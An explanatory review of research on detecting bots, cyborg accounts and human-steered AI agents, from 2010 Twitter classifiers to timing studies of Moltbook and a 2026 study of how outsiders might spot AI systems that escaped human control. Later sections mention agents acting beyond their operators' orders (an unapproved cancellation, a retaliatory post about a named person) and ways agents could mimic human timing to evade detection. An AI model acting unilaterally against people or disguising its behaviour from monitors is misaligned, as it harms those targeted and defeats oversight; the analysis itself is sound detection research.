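Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2010), in *Who is Tweeting on Twitter*, collected 512,407 accounts over about a month in late 2009. They labelled 6,000 by hand, 2,000 each as human, bot and cyborg, usually after reading 60 or more of an account's posts. They counted an account as human if it posted original and specific remarks, such as a complaint about last night's baseball game. Signs of a bot included duplicate posts, spam links, and following many people but soon unfollowing them. A cyborg showed evidence of both human and bot activity. Typically, a person occasionally chatted with friends while a program posted headlines from a news site. The team discarded accounts it could not classify.

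Half of the labelled accounts trained an automatic system and the other half tested it. The system had four parts:

1. *Timing.* The system measured how predictable the gaps between an account's posts were. A program that posts every 30 minutes is very predictable, but a person who posts twice in a minute and then not until evening is not.
2. *Spam content.* A filter like those used for email compared pairs of words in each post with pairs common in known spam, and calculated the probability that the post was spam.
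3. *Account properties.* These included how often the account posted links (an average of 97 links per 100 posts for bots and 29 for humans) and which tool had sent each post, which Twitter then displayed. About 70 per cent of human posts came from the website or a phone, and about 87 per cent of bot posts came from automated tools.
4. *Final classifier.* For each of the three classes, the system multiplied every feature by a weight, added up the results and picked the class with the highest total. The weight on irregular timing was 14.3 for humans, 9.7 for cyborgs and 4.4 for bots, so irregular timing pushed an account towards "human".

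The timing measure is a form of entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty in a sequence. The system first sorted the gaps into bins, such as short, medium and long. It then calculated how much uncertainty remained about the next gap once the previous ones were known:

H(next gap, given the earlier gaps) = H(all the gaps together) − H(the earlier gaps).

With limited data, most long sequences of gaps between posts occur only once, which makes the next gap look perfectly predictable. To correct for this, the system multiplied the share of sequences that occurred only once by the entropy of a single gap, then added the result to its entropy estimate. It repeated the calculation for sequences of different lengths and kept the lowest result. The method needed more than 100 posts per account.

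The test gave these results:

| Label given by hand | System's label: human | System's label: cyborg | System's label: bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 949 | 51 | 0 |
| Cyborg | 98 | 828 | 74 |
| Bot | 0 | 63 | 937 |

The system classified 90.5 per cent of the accounts correctly and never confused a human with a bot. All 286 errors involved cyborgs. Some humans looked like cyborgs because they used phrases common in spam or posted at fairly regular times.

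The same team's *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts* (2012) replaced the weighted sum with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Accuracy rose to 96.0 per cent, but cyborgs remained the hardest class to identify. The new system labelled 3.3 per cent of them as human and 5.1 per cent as bots. The cyborgs it mistook for humans often had owners who replied to followers by hand, which made the timing less regular. Timing was the best single feature, with 82.8 per cent accuracy.

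When the team ran the two systems on the whole collection, the first labelled 48.7 per cent of accounts human, 37.5 per cent cyborg and 13.8 per cent bot. The second labelled 53.2, 36.2 and 10.5 per cent, respectively. These shares include the systems' mistakes. Correcting the first system's shares for the error rates in the table would raise its cyborg share to about 42 per cent.

The accuracy scores are also less impressive than they look, because they measure agreement with the team's own labels. The team looked at links, spam and posting tools when assigning those labels, and the system used the same signals.

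The scores are now mainly of historical interest, because an AI agent can write a long, persuasive post with no links and publish it through an ordinary web browser. The team thought links and posting tools would be very hard for bots to disguise, since a 140-character post had little room for a sales pitch and running a bot on a phone was impractical. Without those two features, the 2012 system's accuracy fell to 88.9 per cent.

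### How much automation makes a cyborg

Chu and colleagues defined a cyborg as a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot". In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018), Gorwa and Guilbeault objected that nobody had established how much automation turns a person into a cyborg, or how much human involvement turns a bot into one. They asked whether someone who schedules posts with TweetDeck, then a popular tool for managing Twitter accounts, should count as a cyborg. They also asked whether a BBC account that posts automatically, with occasional human oversight, is a bot or a cyborg.

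Other researchers classified accounts differently. For *Sifting Robotic from Organic Text* (2015), two people separately classified 1,000 users and counted an account as automated if they noticed any automation. Under this rule, the account of someone who chatted all day and had one automatic news feed would be automated, while Chu and colleagues would call it a cyborg. *Detecting Influence Campaigns in Social Networks Using the Ising Model* (2018) cites Chu and colleagues for the term but describes a cyborg as a real person managing dozens of otherwise automated accounts. An estimate that 36 per cent of accounts are cyborgs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

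It is easier to decide whether a person directed a single scheduled post than whether a person directs a whole account. A person directs a post that they write on Monday and schedule for Tuesday, but not a headline that a program posts under a rule set up last year. An outsider may be unable to tell these posts apart, because an automated tool publishes both at a preset time. No threshold for the whole account would solve this, because the same account can publish both kinds.

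Gorwa and Guilbeault also describe a "ground truth" problem. Detectors learn from accounts that people have labelled, but people are not very good at recognising bots. In an experiment reported in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020), hundreds of experienced social media users spotted older bots 91 per cent of the time and newer ones only 24 per cent. A detector trained on labels like these would learn the labellers' mistakes. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), labelled datasets have nevertheless remained the traditional basis for detecting automated accounts.

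### Automated accounts with human-written posts

In *Social Bots*, Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017) tested deliberately dividing the work between people and software. With a German television station, they created 30 fake Twitter profiles, all running the same program. The program gave each account its own hours of sleep, rest periods and posting limits, with some random variation. It also followed other users to get them to follow back, and unfollowed those who had not done so within about a day. People wrote the posts, because software that could write creative and believable ones would have cost far more to build than everything else.

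The accounts gained about 1,350 followers in just over a week. They then promoted two harmless, humorous hashtags, one of which briefly reached Germany's top 100 trending topics. When the team revealed the experiment, some followers were amused and others were angry or disappointed.

The researchers then used BotOrNot, a leading detector of the time, to score the 27 accounts that had stayed active. BotOrNot drew on more than 1,150 features to estimate the probability that software controlled an account. The scores ranged from 37 to 60 per cent and averaged 48. Only 11 accounts scored above 50 per cent, so a cut-off at that point would have missed the other 16.

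As a group, the accounts still scored significantly higher than a sample of about 1,200 ordinary users. Their timing, friendships and networks looked like those of ordinary German users, but their language and account ages did not. Grimme and colleagues could see this difference only because they already knew which accounts belonged together, which an outsider looking at one account would not have known.

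An earlier study, *Tweets as impact indicators* (2014), found similar problems with much simpler automation. It ran the same detector on 51 accounts that posted links to scientific papers. Only three scored as more likely to be bots than humans, although the study had selected many of the accounts because their names or descriptions suggested automation.

### From single accounts to groups

If software controls many accounts at once, their coordination may reveal them. Cresci classified 236 detectors published since 2010 and found that researchers increasingly looked for coordination within groups of accounts. In 2018, new group detectors outnumbered new single-account detectors for the first time.

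One of the methods Cresci describes turns each account's history into a string of letters, one per action. With P for a post, R for a reply and S for a share, one account's history might be PPSRSP and another's PSRSPP. Both contain PSRSP in that order, and a match still counts if other actions come in between. Two people could easily match over six actions, but if a large group of accounts shares a sequence hundreds of actions long, a single program is probably running them.

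This approach avoids having to decide whether each account looks human. It can also work without labelled examples, and one person's occasional replies are less likely to hide an entire network. But Cresci warns that it can miss small, loosely coordinated groups and mistake highly coordinated humans, such as devoted political supporters, for bots. It also doesn't help with a lone account like MJ Rathbun's, which has no group to match.

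Another approach compares an account's behavior at different times. *Cyborgs for strategic communication on social media* (Ng, Robertson and Carley, 2024) treats an account as a cyborg if a detector sometimes classifies it as a bot and sometimes as a human. The study covered 3.1 million Twitter users. Most of the cyborgs were genuine activists and public figures, on all sides of political debates, who periodically added automation to their own posting, so identifying an account as a cyborg is not evidence of deception.

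This definition fits a hybrid actor better than a single label for the account's whole life, because it allows for a person who steers only some of the time. But it depends heavily on the detector. With a threshold of 50 per cent, an account that scores 48 per cent one week and 52 per cent the next would switch from human to bot, even if nobody had changed how it was run. All 27 of Grimme and colleagues' accounts ran the same program, and their scores fell on both sides of that threshold. The method therefore needs to ignore small changes. Even a large change shows only that the account's behaviour changed, which could be because its owner installed a new program.

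### When language models write the posts

In the German experiment, people wrote the words and software published them. Some political campaigns now do the reverse. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes apps that send supporters an AI-written message to post from their own accounts, a practice it calls "cyborg propaganda". The software can give each supporter a different version, adapted to their background and usual style. One such product, LogiVote, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

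A detector looking for automated accounts would find little here, because a real person with a real history presses the button. Identical wording once exposed such campaigns, but a language model can produce thousands of variations at almost no cost. Kunst and colleagues argue that this variation defeats systems that look for repeated text. Their argument is conceptual and they did not test detectors. They also acknowledge conflicting evidence on how well models imitate an individual's style. Timing may still reveal a campaign if thousands of people post within minutes of a notification, but the organiser could stagger the notifications.

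In this arrangement, the account holder has approved every post, so a person has directed each one. The organiser who chose the message may not appear in the account. An investigator who established that a human had posted the message would still have to find out who had asked them to.

Investigators can still find networks of accounts that language models run directly. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024) reported that the security company CyberCX had identified at least 5,000 X accounts controlled by a language model based in China. The model reworded real users' divisive posts and published them as new posts and replies. Rewording posts therefore does not make a network undetectable, but this case does not show what share of such networks investigators find.

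*Social Media Bot Detection Research* (Rodič, 2025) reviewed 49 works and found that Twitter was still the main platform studied. Detection scores from before 2025 mostly measure how well detectors recognised older software on Twitter, so they are a poor guide to how well a detector would recognise a current AI agent on GitHub.

### False alarms when cyborgs are rare

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose 5 per cent of accounts are cyborgs, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them and clears 95 per cent of the rest. Of 10,000 accounts, 500 are cyborgs, and the detector flags 450 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 9,500, which is 475 accounts. Only 450 of the 925 flagged accounts, or 49 per cent, are cyborgs.

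The result depends heavily on how common cyborgs are:

| Share of accounts that are cyborgs | Cyborgs flagged per 10,000 accounts | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 37.5% | 3,375 | 313 | 92% |

The last row uses the share that Chu and colleagues estimated in 2010. False alarms are a minor problem at that share, but the estimate counts everyone who had connected a blog feed to their account. A narrower definition, such as accounts where an AI agent writes some of the posts, might include far fewer accounts, which would make the proportion of false alarms much larger.

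Published accuracy figures can overstate how reliable a "cyborg" label is in practice, because researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of each class. In the 2010 test, a third of the accounts were cyborgs, and 88 per cent of the accounts the system labelled "cyborg" were correctly labelled. With the same error rates in a population of 85 per cent humans, 10 per cent bots and 5 per cent cyborgs, that figure would fall to 45 per cent.

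Reducing false alarms makes flags more reliable than catching more cyborgs does. If the detector in the example caught 99 per cent of cyborgs instead of 90, the share of correct flags would rise only from 49 to 51 per cent. If it instead cleared 99 per cent of the other accounts, the share would rise to 83 per cent. Giving the accounts flagged by the original detector a second, equally accurate test would raise the share from 49 to 94 per cent, but only if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. Two detectors that both rely on regular timing would probably flag the same people who post on a regular schedule. A platform should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, not as grounds for suspending an account.

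### What carries over to AI agents

These methods aim to detect whether software is involved, which is usually already known with an AI agent. A perfect bot detector could have confirmed that MJ Rathbun was not a human pretending to be an agent, but it could not have shown whether the operator had ordered the post about Shambaugh.

Labeling the whole account doesn't help with that question either. The purchasing agent's account would count as a cyborg all week, for both the approved orders and the unapproved cancellation. The posting tool is also much less useful as a clue than it was on Twitter in 2009, when it could separate a post typed on the website from one sent by a news feed. An agent uses the same tools whether or not its operator has told it what to do.

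Group detection may still help show that several agents have the same operator, but it doesn't show which actions that person ordered. Comparing an account with its past behaviour is more promising. Researchers have begun to ask whether the timing of an agent's actions shows when someone is steering it.

Reliable labels should be easier to get for agents than they were for Twitter accounts. Chu and colleagues had to infer from old posts who had been in control. Researchers who run their own agents can record every order they give and then test whether an outsider can identify which acts resulted from those orders. The results might not apply to real operators, who may give vaguer orders or try to hide them.

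False alarms are a problem when testing individual acts as well as accounts. Suppose an operator directs 5 per cent of an agent's acts, and a test correctly flags 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Just over half of the flagged acts will be ones the operator did not direct.

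## Using timing to tell steered agents from autonomous ones

An agent started by a timer should post at fairly regular intervals. A person can send it an order at any moment, which should make the intervals less regular. An outsider might therefore be able to detect human steering from public timestamps alone. In early 2026, researchers could test this on tens of thousands of accounts on a website for AI agents.

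### Moltbook and its wake-ups

Moltbook is a social network that opened in late January 2026. It resembles Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watch. Meta bought it that March, as Wilson, Dang and colleagues note in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026).

Moltbook was built for OpenClaw agents. An owner installs the site's instruction file, which tells the agent to add Moltbook to its regular wake-ups. On each visit, the agent downloads a checklist and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared archived copies of these files and found that Moltbook originally instructed agents to visit every four hours, then changed this to every 30 minutes on 5 February.

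Within days of Moltbook's launch, agents were debating their own consciousness, promoting a religion called Crustafarianism and posting manifestos against humanity. Some commentators took this as a sign of emerging machine intelligence. The security company Wiz then found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, about 17,000 people were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that no one could verify whether a post came from an agent or a person posing as one.

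The ratio of agents to owners is weak evidence of steering. Someone with 88 agents would struggle to direct every post by hand, so the ratio could just as easily mean most owners were paying little attention. Researchers had to look at what the accounts did to find out how many agents people were steering.

### Li's method

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, proposed using the wake-up schedule as a fingerprint. The method has four steps:

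1. Collect the times of an account's posts. Leave out its comments, which are often reactions to other accounts.
2. Calculate the gaps between consecutive posts, discarding any under one second as duplicate submissions.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. The result is the coefficient of variation.
4. Label the account autonomous if the result is below 0.5 and human-influenced if it is above 1.0. Anything in between is mixed.

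The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts, divided by their mean. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one whose gaps average four hours with a standard deviation of two hours scores 0.5. Dividing by the mean lets us compare an account that posts hourly with one that posts daily. Unlike the entropy measure that Chu and colleagues used on Twitter, the coefficient ignores the order of the gaps.

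Li collected 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first 14 days. Of the 55,932 agents in the data, 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum needed to label an agent.

| Coefficient of variation | Label | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The study also traced six themes that had attracted attention outside Moltbook. For each theme, it searched for the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords and looked up the author's label.

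| Theme | Label of the first account to mention it |
|---|---|
| Consciousness | Human-influenced |
| Crustafarianism | Human-influenced |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Human-influenced |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (0.88) |
| A secret language | Too few posts to classify |
| Calling an owner "my human" | Too few posts to classify |

Li concluded that people had driven most of the viral stories, and noted that none of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account. The phrase "my human" likely came from Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day, so Li attributed this theme to the platform.

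The absence of autonomous accounts from the list is weaker evidence than it seems. Only four of the six originators had a label, and only 15.3 per cent of labelled accounts were autonomous. Four labelled accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The keywords were also broad. A post containing the word "existence" counted as about consciousness, and one containing "humans are" counted as hostile, so the earliest match may have been unrelated to what later went viral.

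### Accounts that get the wrong label

Suppose an agent posts every four hours on a timer, and its operator orders one extra post half an hour after a scheduled one. The gaps are 4, 4, 4, 0.5, 3.5, 4 and 4 hours. Dividing their standard deviation of 1.21 hours by their mean of 3.43 hours gives a score of about 0.35, so the account passes as autonomous. Yet the extra post could be the only one that matters, such as an attack on a named person. More scheduled posts would lower the score and make the order even harder to detect.

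Now suppose that nobody gives the agent any orders, but the computer it runs on is off for two days. The gaps between posts are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 48 hours, with a mean of 12.8 and a standard deviation of 17.6. The score is about 1.4, so the account is classified as human-influenced, even though the most anyone may have done is switch the computer off.

A change of schedule has a similar effect. If an agent posts on every visit, every four hours one day and every 30 minutes the next, it scores about 1.2 even though it kept to its schedule on both days. Moltbook made this change in the middle of the period that Li studied, but the paper describes only the four-hour minimum. The underlying wake-ups also varied between agents. OpenClaw usually woke them every 30 minutes, but it woke some agents that used Anthropic's models every hour, according to Shapira and colleagues.

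An agent that wakes regularly may also post irregularly, because it may look at the feed and decide not to write anything. Suppose it wakes exactly every four hours and has the same chance, p, of posting each time. The gaps between its posts then average 1/p wake-ups, with a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so the coefficient of variation tends towards √(1 − p). This is about 0.87 for an agent that posts on a quarter of its wake-ups, and it falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three-quarters of them.

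Some agents are apparently much more selective than that. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of how people keep their agents' output fresh, one agent, asked about its Moltbook posts, replied, "Most of what I draft never posts." Another described itself as posting "not on a schedule". Agents' descriptions of their own habits are not reliable evidence, but operators can set such habits. Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen agents on Moltbook and gave four of them different personality files, which included rules on how often to post. They told one to speak rarely, and its posting pattern would reflect that standing instruction even if nobody sent it another message.

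Purely random triggers produce a score near 1. If an agent posts whenever an email arrives, and emails arrive independently at a steady average rate, the gaps between posts follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. With a long enough record, about half of such accounts would score just above the threshold for human influence and half just below it, even though no person steers any of them.

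Chance affects the score more when an account has only a few posts. Five posts give four gaps, and four random gaps have a 13 to 20 per cent chance of scoring below 0.5, depending on which common formula for the standard deviation the analyst uses. Some accounts could therefore be labelled autonomous only because their first few posts happened to be evenly spaced.

### Irregular accounts that software was clearly running

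Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same coefficient for the 100 most active accounts that were still posting in early March. They classed 99 of them as irregular, with scores well above 0.7. Software was almost certainly running these accounts, because 26 per cent of the gaps between their actions were shorter than a second. The busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These agents worked in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, which produces a high coefficient.

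This shows that irregular timing is normal for automated accounts that work in batches. It does not directly refute Li, who excluded comments and sub-second gaps for this kind of reason. But an agent that publishes three posts a few seconds apart each morning would get a high score even under Li's rules.

In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) replies to Li that agents can act outside their schedule because another account mentions them, because the site limits their requests and they try again later, or because their owner has run out of paid model use. Lewis concludes that regular timing can settle whether an account is automated, while irregular timing is only evidence that a person is involved.

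One of Li's own cases illustrates the problem. The first account to mention consciousness did so on 28 January, in a post about error correction in several fields. Li thought the post was sophisticated enough to suggest that a person had composed it carefully. The account was probably Dominus, since Lewis cites a Dominus post on the same subject from the site's first days. That night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, and no person could have typed it in that time.

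The comment's speed does not rule out steering either. The owner could have told the agent to comment on whatever it liked, and the software would have worked through the feed at its own pace. Dominus wrote that its owner answered requests for direction with "figure it out" or "you decide". If that is true, the owner was sending live orders but leaving the content to the agent, much as MJ Rathbun's operator did with "respond how you want".

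Regular timing has a similar limit. It can show that a timer started the agent, but a person may have written the exact text that the timer publishes. Even an agent that chooses its own words follows its operator's standing instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on Moltbook, points out that an operator can use these instructions to tell the agent to spread spam. At best, timing can help separate live orders from standing instructions, but it cannot identify accounts free of human influence.

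### Checking the labels against other evidence

The obvious way to test the method is to apply it to accounts whose operators recorded every order. Li acknowledges having had no such accounts, and instead looked for other signs that should accompany human influence.

An early version of Li's study, based on 91,792 posts from the first ten days, seemed to link irregular timing to human prompting. Among the accounts with the most regular timing, 18.3 per cent belonged to owners with no followers on X, compared with 28.5 per cent among the most irregular. Li interpreted the lack of followers as a sign that an account was disposable. Irregular accounts also scored higher for promotional language and other supposed marks of human prompting.

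In the 14-day dataset, the link with content disappeared. Li reports a Cramér's V of 0.04 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), which was not statistically significant. The association with ownership was just as weak. Li now describes these signals as measuring different aspects of an agent's behaviour. That may be right, since an autonomous agent can post advertisements and a person can tell an agent to write a thoughtful essay, but it means neither signal supports the timing labels.

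Other results changed between versions. The autonomous share fell from 26.5 to 15.3 per cent, partly because a longer record gives an account more chances to have an unusual gap. The minimum number of posts also rose from three to five. Discussions started by autonomous accounts attracted more comments on average than those started by human-influenced ones in the early version (24.8 against 21.8), but fewer in the later version (14.7 against 24.3). Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

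### The restart test

The main remaining support comes from Moltbook's restart after the security breach took it offline. When the site came back, each agent's login didn't work until its owner renewed it. Li found that 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. The proposed explanation is that people who were actively steering their agents noticed the restart sooner than the owners of unattended agents.

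That is a reasonable prediction, but the outage could have produced much of the difference. An account that posted both before and after it has one very long gap. Li mentions removing gaps of under a second, but not this one. If an agent otherwise posted exactly every four hours, a 44-hour gap would keep its score above 1 until it had accumulated 77 regular gaps. Those gaps would take almost 13 days, which together with the outage is longer than the 14 days of data. So any agent that kept a perfect four-hour schedule, posted on both sides of the outage, and posted often enough to get a label would count as human-influenced.

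Accounts that returned right after the restart had usually been active before it, so most of them would have had this gap. The overall figure also includes accounts that joined later or never came back, which would not have it. Early returners could therefore look more irregular even if nobody was steering them. A fairer test would score each account only on its posts before the outage, then check whether the irregular accounts returned sooner.

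The comparison figure of 36.9 per cent is also doubtful, because it almost exactly matches the irregular share in the ten-day version, 36.8 per cent. In the full dataset the share is 54.8 per cent, so the contrast with 87.7 per cent may be considerably smaller than it appears in the paper.

The dates of the outage are inconsistent too. Li repeatedly says it lasted 44 hours, but the methods section puts it between 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, which is about 68 hours. A start on 1 February, the date in one passage of the introduction, would fit the 44 hours. With either start date, Moltbook should have been silent on 2 February. Yet Lewis quotes a post from that day, Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February, and Li's own data include 101 comments from four accounts on 2 February. The outage may have been partial, or one of the dates may be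 wrong. Either way, it is uncertain which accounts were the first to return.

Li also gives conflicting accounts of what the login reset did. In the introduction, Li writes that human-run agents returned first because unattended ones had to wait for their owners to notice the outage. In the methods section, Li writes that the reset disrupted human prompting while autonomous activity persisted, which suggests that unattended agents should have returned first. Since every agent needed its owner to renew the login, an early return is mainly evidence that the owner was attentive, and an attentive owner may check an agent every hour without ever telling it what to post.

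### Whether the four-hour rhythm existed

The method also depends on agents having a regular rhythm that people can disturb. In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) looked for a four-hour cycle in a separate archive of Moltbook's first week, before the switch to a 30-minute cycle. One test measured how closely activity clustered at the same point in each four-hour cycle, and the result was 0.03 on a scale from 0 (no clustering) to 1 (perfect clustering). A search for repeating patterns also found no dominant four-hour cycle.

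Individual agents could still have been regular. If agents start at different times, such as noon and 13:10, each can keep a perfect four-hour schedule while their combined activity is spread evenly over the day. Eziz acknowledges this and draws no conclusion about single accounts. But the result means the four-hour rhythm is an assumption taken from Moltbook's instructions, which agents did not always follow. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents largely ignored general advice in those instructions, such as upvoting good posts, until Moltbook made it a specific step in the checklist.

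### What timing can support

Across a large population, the method can show that accounts differ in how regularly they post and that very few kept to a strict timetable. Estimating the share of accounts that people were steering also requires the method's error rates, which nobody has measured. Suppose it labels 90 per cent of steered accounts as human-influenced, but also 10 per cent of unattended ones. If it labelled 54.8 per cent of all accounts as human-influenced, people would have been steering 56 per cent of them. If it instead mislabelled 40 per cent of unattended accounts, because of outages and changed schedules, the same result would put the steered share at only about 30 per cent.

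Neither estimate would cover the 82 per cent of agents with fewer than five posts. Leaving them out probably matters, because someone who wants to stage a single provocative post has no reason to keep using the account. Two of the six viral themes began with accounts that had posted too little to classify.

An experiment could measure the missing error rates. Wilson and colleagues ran their own agents on Moltbook under controlled conditions, using scheduled jobs to start each one about 400 times in a week. They studied the length, wording and topics of posts, but a similar study could have researchers tell agents to write some posts at recorded times and shut some agents down for a day.

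Comparing two populations is safer than estimating the share that people steer, provided both populations have the same schedule and the same length of record. If agents on one platform became less regular after a news story, and nothing else had changed, more human prompting would be a plausible explanation. Too much else changed on Moltbook to support that inference. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified three changes to the instruction files during the 14 days Li studied alone, including new limits on what agents could do in their first 24 hours.

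Timing is more convincing as evidence that several accounts share a controller. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all the comments in Li's first ten days of data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person ran all four with a script, which seems likely. That person directed the campaign but probably did not approve each of the 131,399 comments, so neither "autonomous" nor "human-influenced" describes the accounts well.

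For a single account, a low score over many posts is good evidence that a timer was starting the agent. It does not show that every post was autonomous, and operators can imitate a schedule to hide their involvement. A high score is a reason to ask the operator about outages, changed settings and messages, but it is not enough to accuse anyone of steering. The score describes the whole account, so it cannot identify which posts a person ordered. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that for most individual posts, no outside observer can tell whether a person ordered them.

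An investigator who knows the agent's actual schedule can learn more by checking each gap against it than by relying on a single average. In the example with the extra post, the gaps of 0.5 and 3.5 hours add up to the scheduled 4, so the timer evidently kept running and something else triggered one post. The investigator can then check whether that post came from the operator, a reply to another account or a retry after an error.

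## Judging whether one particular act was directed

*Behind the Prompt* argues that nothing outsiders can observe about a single post, including its timing, can settle whether a person ordered it, however good their tools become.

### Why the post alone is not proof

An agent might write a post that nobody ordered. The same post could have appeared if its operator had privately told it to write about that topic, in that style, at about that time. An outsider who sees only the post can't tell which happened.

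In the formal version, each post has a hidden value, z, which is 0 if the agent produced the post autonomously and 1 if a person directed it. X is what an outsider can observe: the text, the timing, the community where the post appeared, the votes and the replies. The paper conjectures that if operators can give their agents any private instructions beforehand, z is not identifiable from X for an individual post. In statistics, an unknown is not identifiable if different values of it are compatible with the same observations, so collecting more observations of the same kind doesn't help determine it.

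Steering ranges from telling an agent to "be helpful" to giving it an exact text to post at a set time and place. The paper considers only these two extremes, because if observers cannot tell them apart, they cannot make finer distinctions either. Its main example of a private instruction is the system prompt, the text that configures a model before it starts work, but the argument also applies to extra training and live feedback.

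The one exception is when an unexpected public event happens at a known time and the agent posts about it two seconds later. Nobody could have read the news, written an order and sent it that quickly, so the post is more likely to be autonomous. A slow reaction does not settle the question, since an agent that wakes every half hour also reacts slowly. The event also has to be one that the operator could not have planned for. Maintainers often close proposed changes, so an operator could tell an agent in advance how to retaliate, and even an instant reply would not rule that out.

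### From possible to probable

The argument establishes that an order could have produced any given post. It does not establish that an order was as likely to produce it as an agent acting alone. Bayes' rule shows why this matters:

odds that a person directed the post = odds before seeing it × P(X if directed) / P(X if autonomous).

*Behind the Prompt* shows that the first probability in the fraction is above zero. The post would be worthless as evidence only if the two probabilities were equal.

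Suppose an operator orders 10 per cent of an agent's posts, so the starting odds that any given post was ordered are 1 to 9. The agent then praises an obscure brand of fishing reel, an hour after its operator put some on sale. If 1 in 5 ordered posts would be like that, but only 1 in 500 autonomous posts would, such a post is 100 times as likely with an order as without one. The odds that it was ordered rise to 100 to 9, a probability of about 92 per cent. A post about the weather, equally common with and without an order, would leave the probability at 10 per cent.

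An operator who expects an investigation can avoid giving such obvious orders. The more closely the orders match what the agent would have done anyway, the closer the fraction gets to 1 and the less an outsider can learn. The paper's pessimistic conclusion therefore holds for a careful operator with something to hide but is too strong for a careless one.

Careless operators may be common. When researchers searched 370,737 Moltbook posts for certain word patterns, 26.8 per cent appeared to disclose private information such as passwords, locations or the operator's identity. The researchers treat such leaks as possible signs of orchestration and say that their absence proves nothing. The absence of a leak isn't proof, but if a leak makes it more likely that a post was directed, the lack of one must make it slightly less likely. Suppose 30 per cent of directed posts and 10 per cent of autonomous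 ones contained leaks. Finding a leak would then triple the odds that a post was directed, and finding none would multiply them by 0.78. Nobody has measured the real rates, and an agent may reveal where its operator lives without having been told to post anything.

### What groups of agents can reveal

Patterns across many agents are easier to establish. *Behind the Prompt* scored Moltbook accounts on five signals, including a verified email address and a confirmed link to an owner, then compared the top 40 per cent with the bottom 40 per cent. The high scorers were active in an average of 2.31 communities, compared with 1.15 for the low scorers, and were much less likely to post only once. They also received more upvotes, but one of the five signals was a reputation score like Reddit's, which probably depends on upvotes.

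Each group has about 18,750 agents, so chance has little effect on these comparisons. If the agents behave independently, Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper cites, implies that an observed share will be within one percentage point of the true one at least 95 per cent of the time. But the researchers didn't know which accounts people were steering. These precise figures compare established accounts with marginal ones, and steering may have little to do with the difference.

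A platform could estimate how often operators direct their agents' posts by picking posts at random and requiring the operators to show the messages that led to them. If 80 out of 400 operators, all honest, had ordered the sampled post, the share of directed posts would be about 20 per cent, give or take four percentage points. In the next disputed case, an investigator could then use 20 per cent as the starting probability that the post was directed, instead of guessing.

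### What experts and observers look for

Security specialists have suggested other signs. For a June 2026 study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, Bollinger and colleagues asked a cybersecurity practitioner, a cybersecurity researcher and an AI safety evaluator how an autonomous AI would behave differently from one under human direction.

All three experts distrusted timing as evidence of whether a person had directed an act. Attackers have long added random delays to their software to make it look less mechanical, and an AI could do the same or act only during office hours. One expert doubted that an AI's timing would differ from a person's in the first place, because an agent with no deadline might work through a task in ordinary steps.

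They also expected little difference in single actions, such as how an agent responds when a firewall blocks it, though differences might appear over a whole operation. Human criminals usually buy stolen passwords or tools from one another, which leaves traces in online markets, while an AI could do everything itself. One expert also mentioned decisions too odd for a rational human attacker, such as an AI's attempt to submit fabricated research to an open-source project.

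The experts were most confident in signs from the output. The first was far more work than the task needed. For example, an autonomous AI hiding malicious code might disguise the entire program, while a person might disguise one function and rename a few variables. The second was a mismatch between ability and goal, such as using techniques as advanced as a government agency's against a trivial target.

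These opinions have not been tested against data, as Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge. All three experts agreed that nobody had yet documented a fully autonomous attack they could learn from. Security teams generally do not record whether an attack involved AI, so there is little data for a test. Other practitioners interviewed for the same study thought more highly of timing and considered it the most immediately usable sign, though one expected agents to imitate lunch breaks and holidays before long.

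Excessive thoroughness may be good evidence that software did the work but poor evidence about whether anyone ordered it. The expert's example compares an AI with a person who does the work by hand and gets tired, but a person who directs an agent does not have to do the work. Someone could type "hide this function", and the agent might still disguise the whole program.

Ordinary observers struggle even with the simpler question of whether a person or an AI is in control. Li, Dendo and colleagues (2026), in *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?*, showed 50 people eight short videos of a humanoid robot. A remote human operator supplied the robot's speech, facial expressions and gestures in some videos, and AI generated them in the others, with the same face and voice in both. Viewers rated each video from −10 (AI) to 10 (human).

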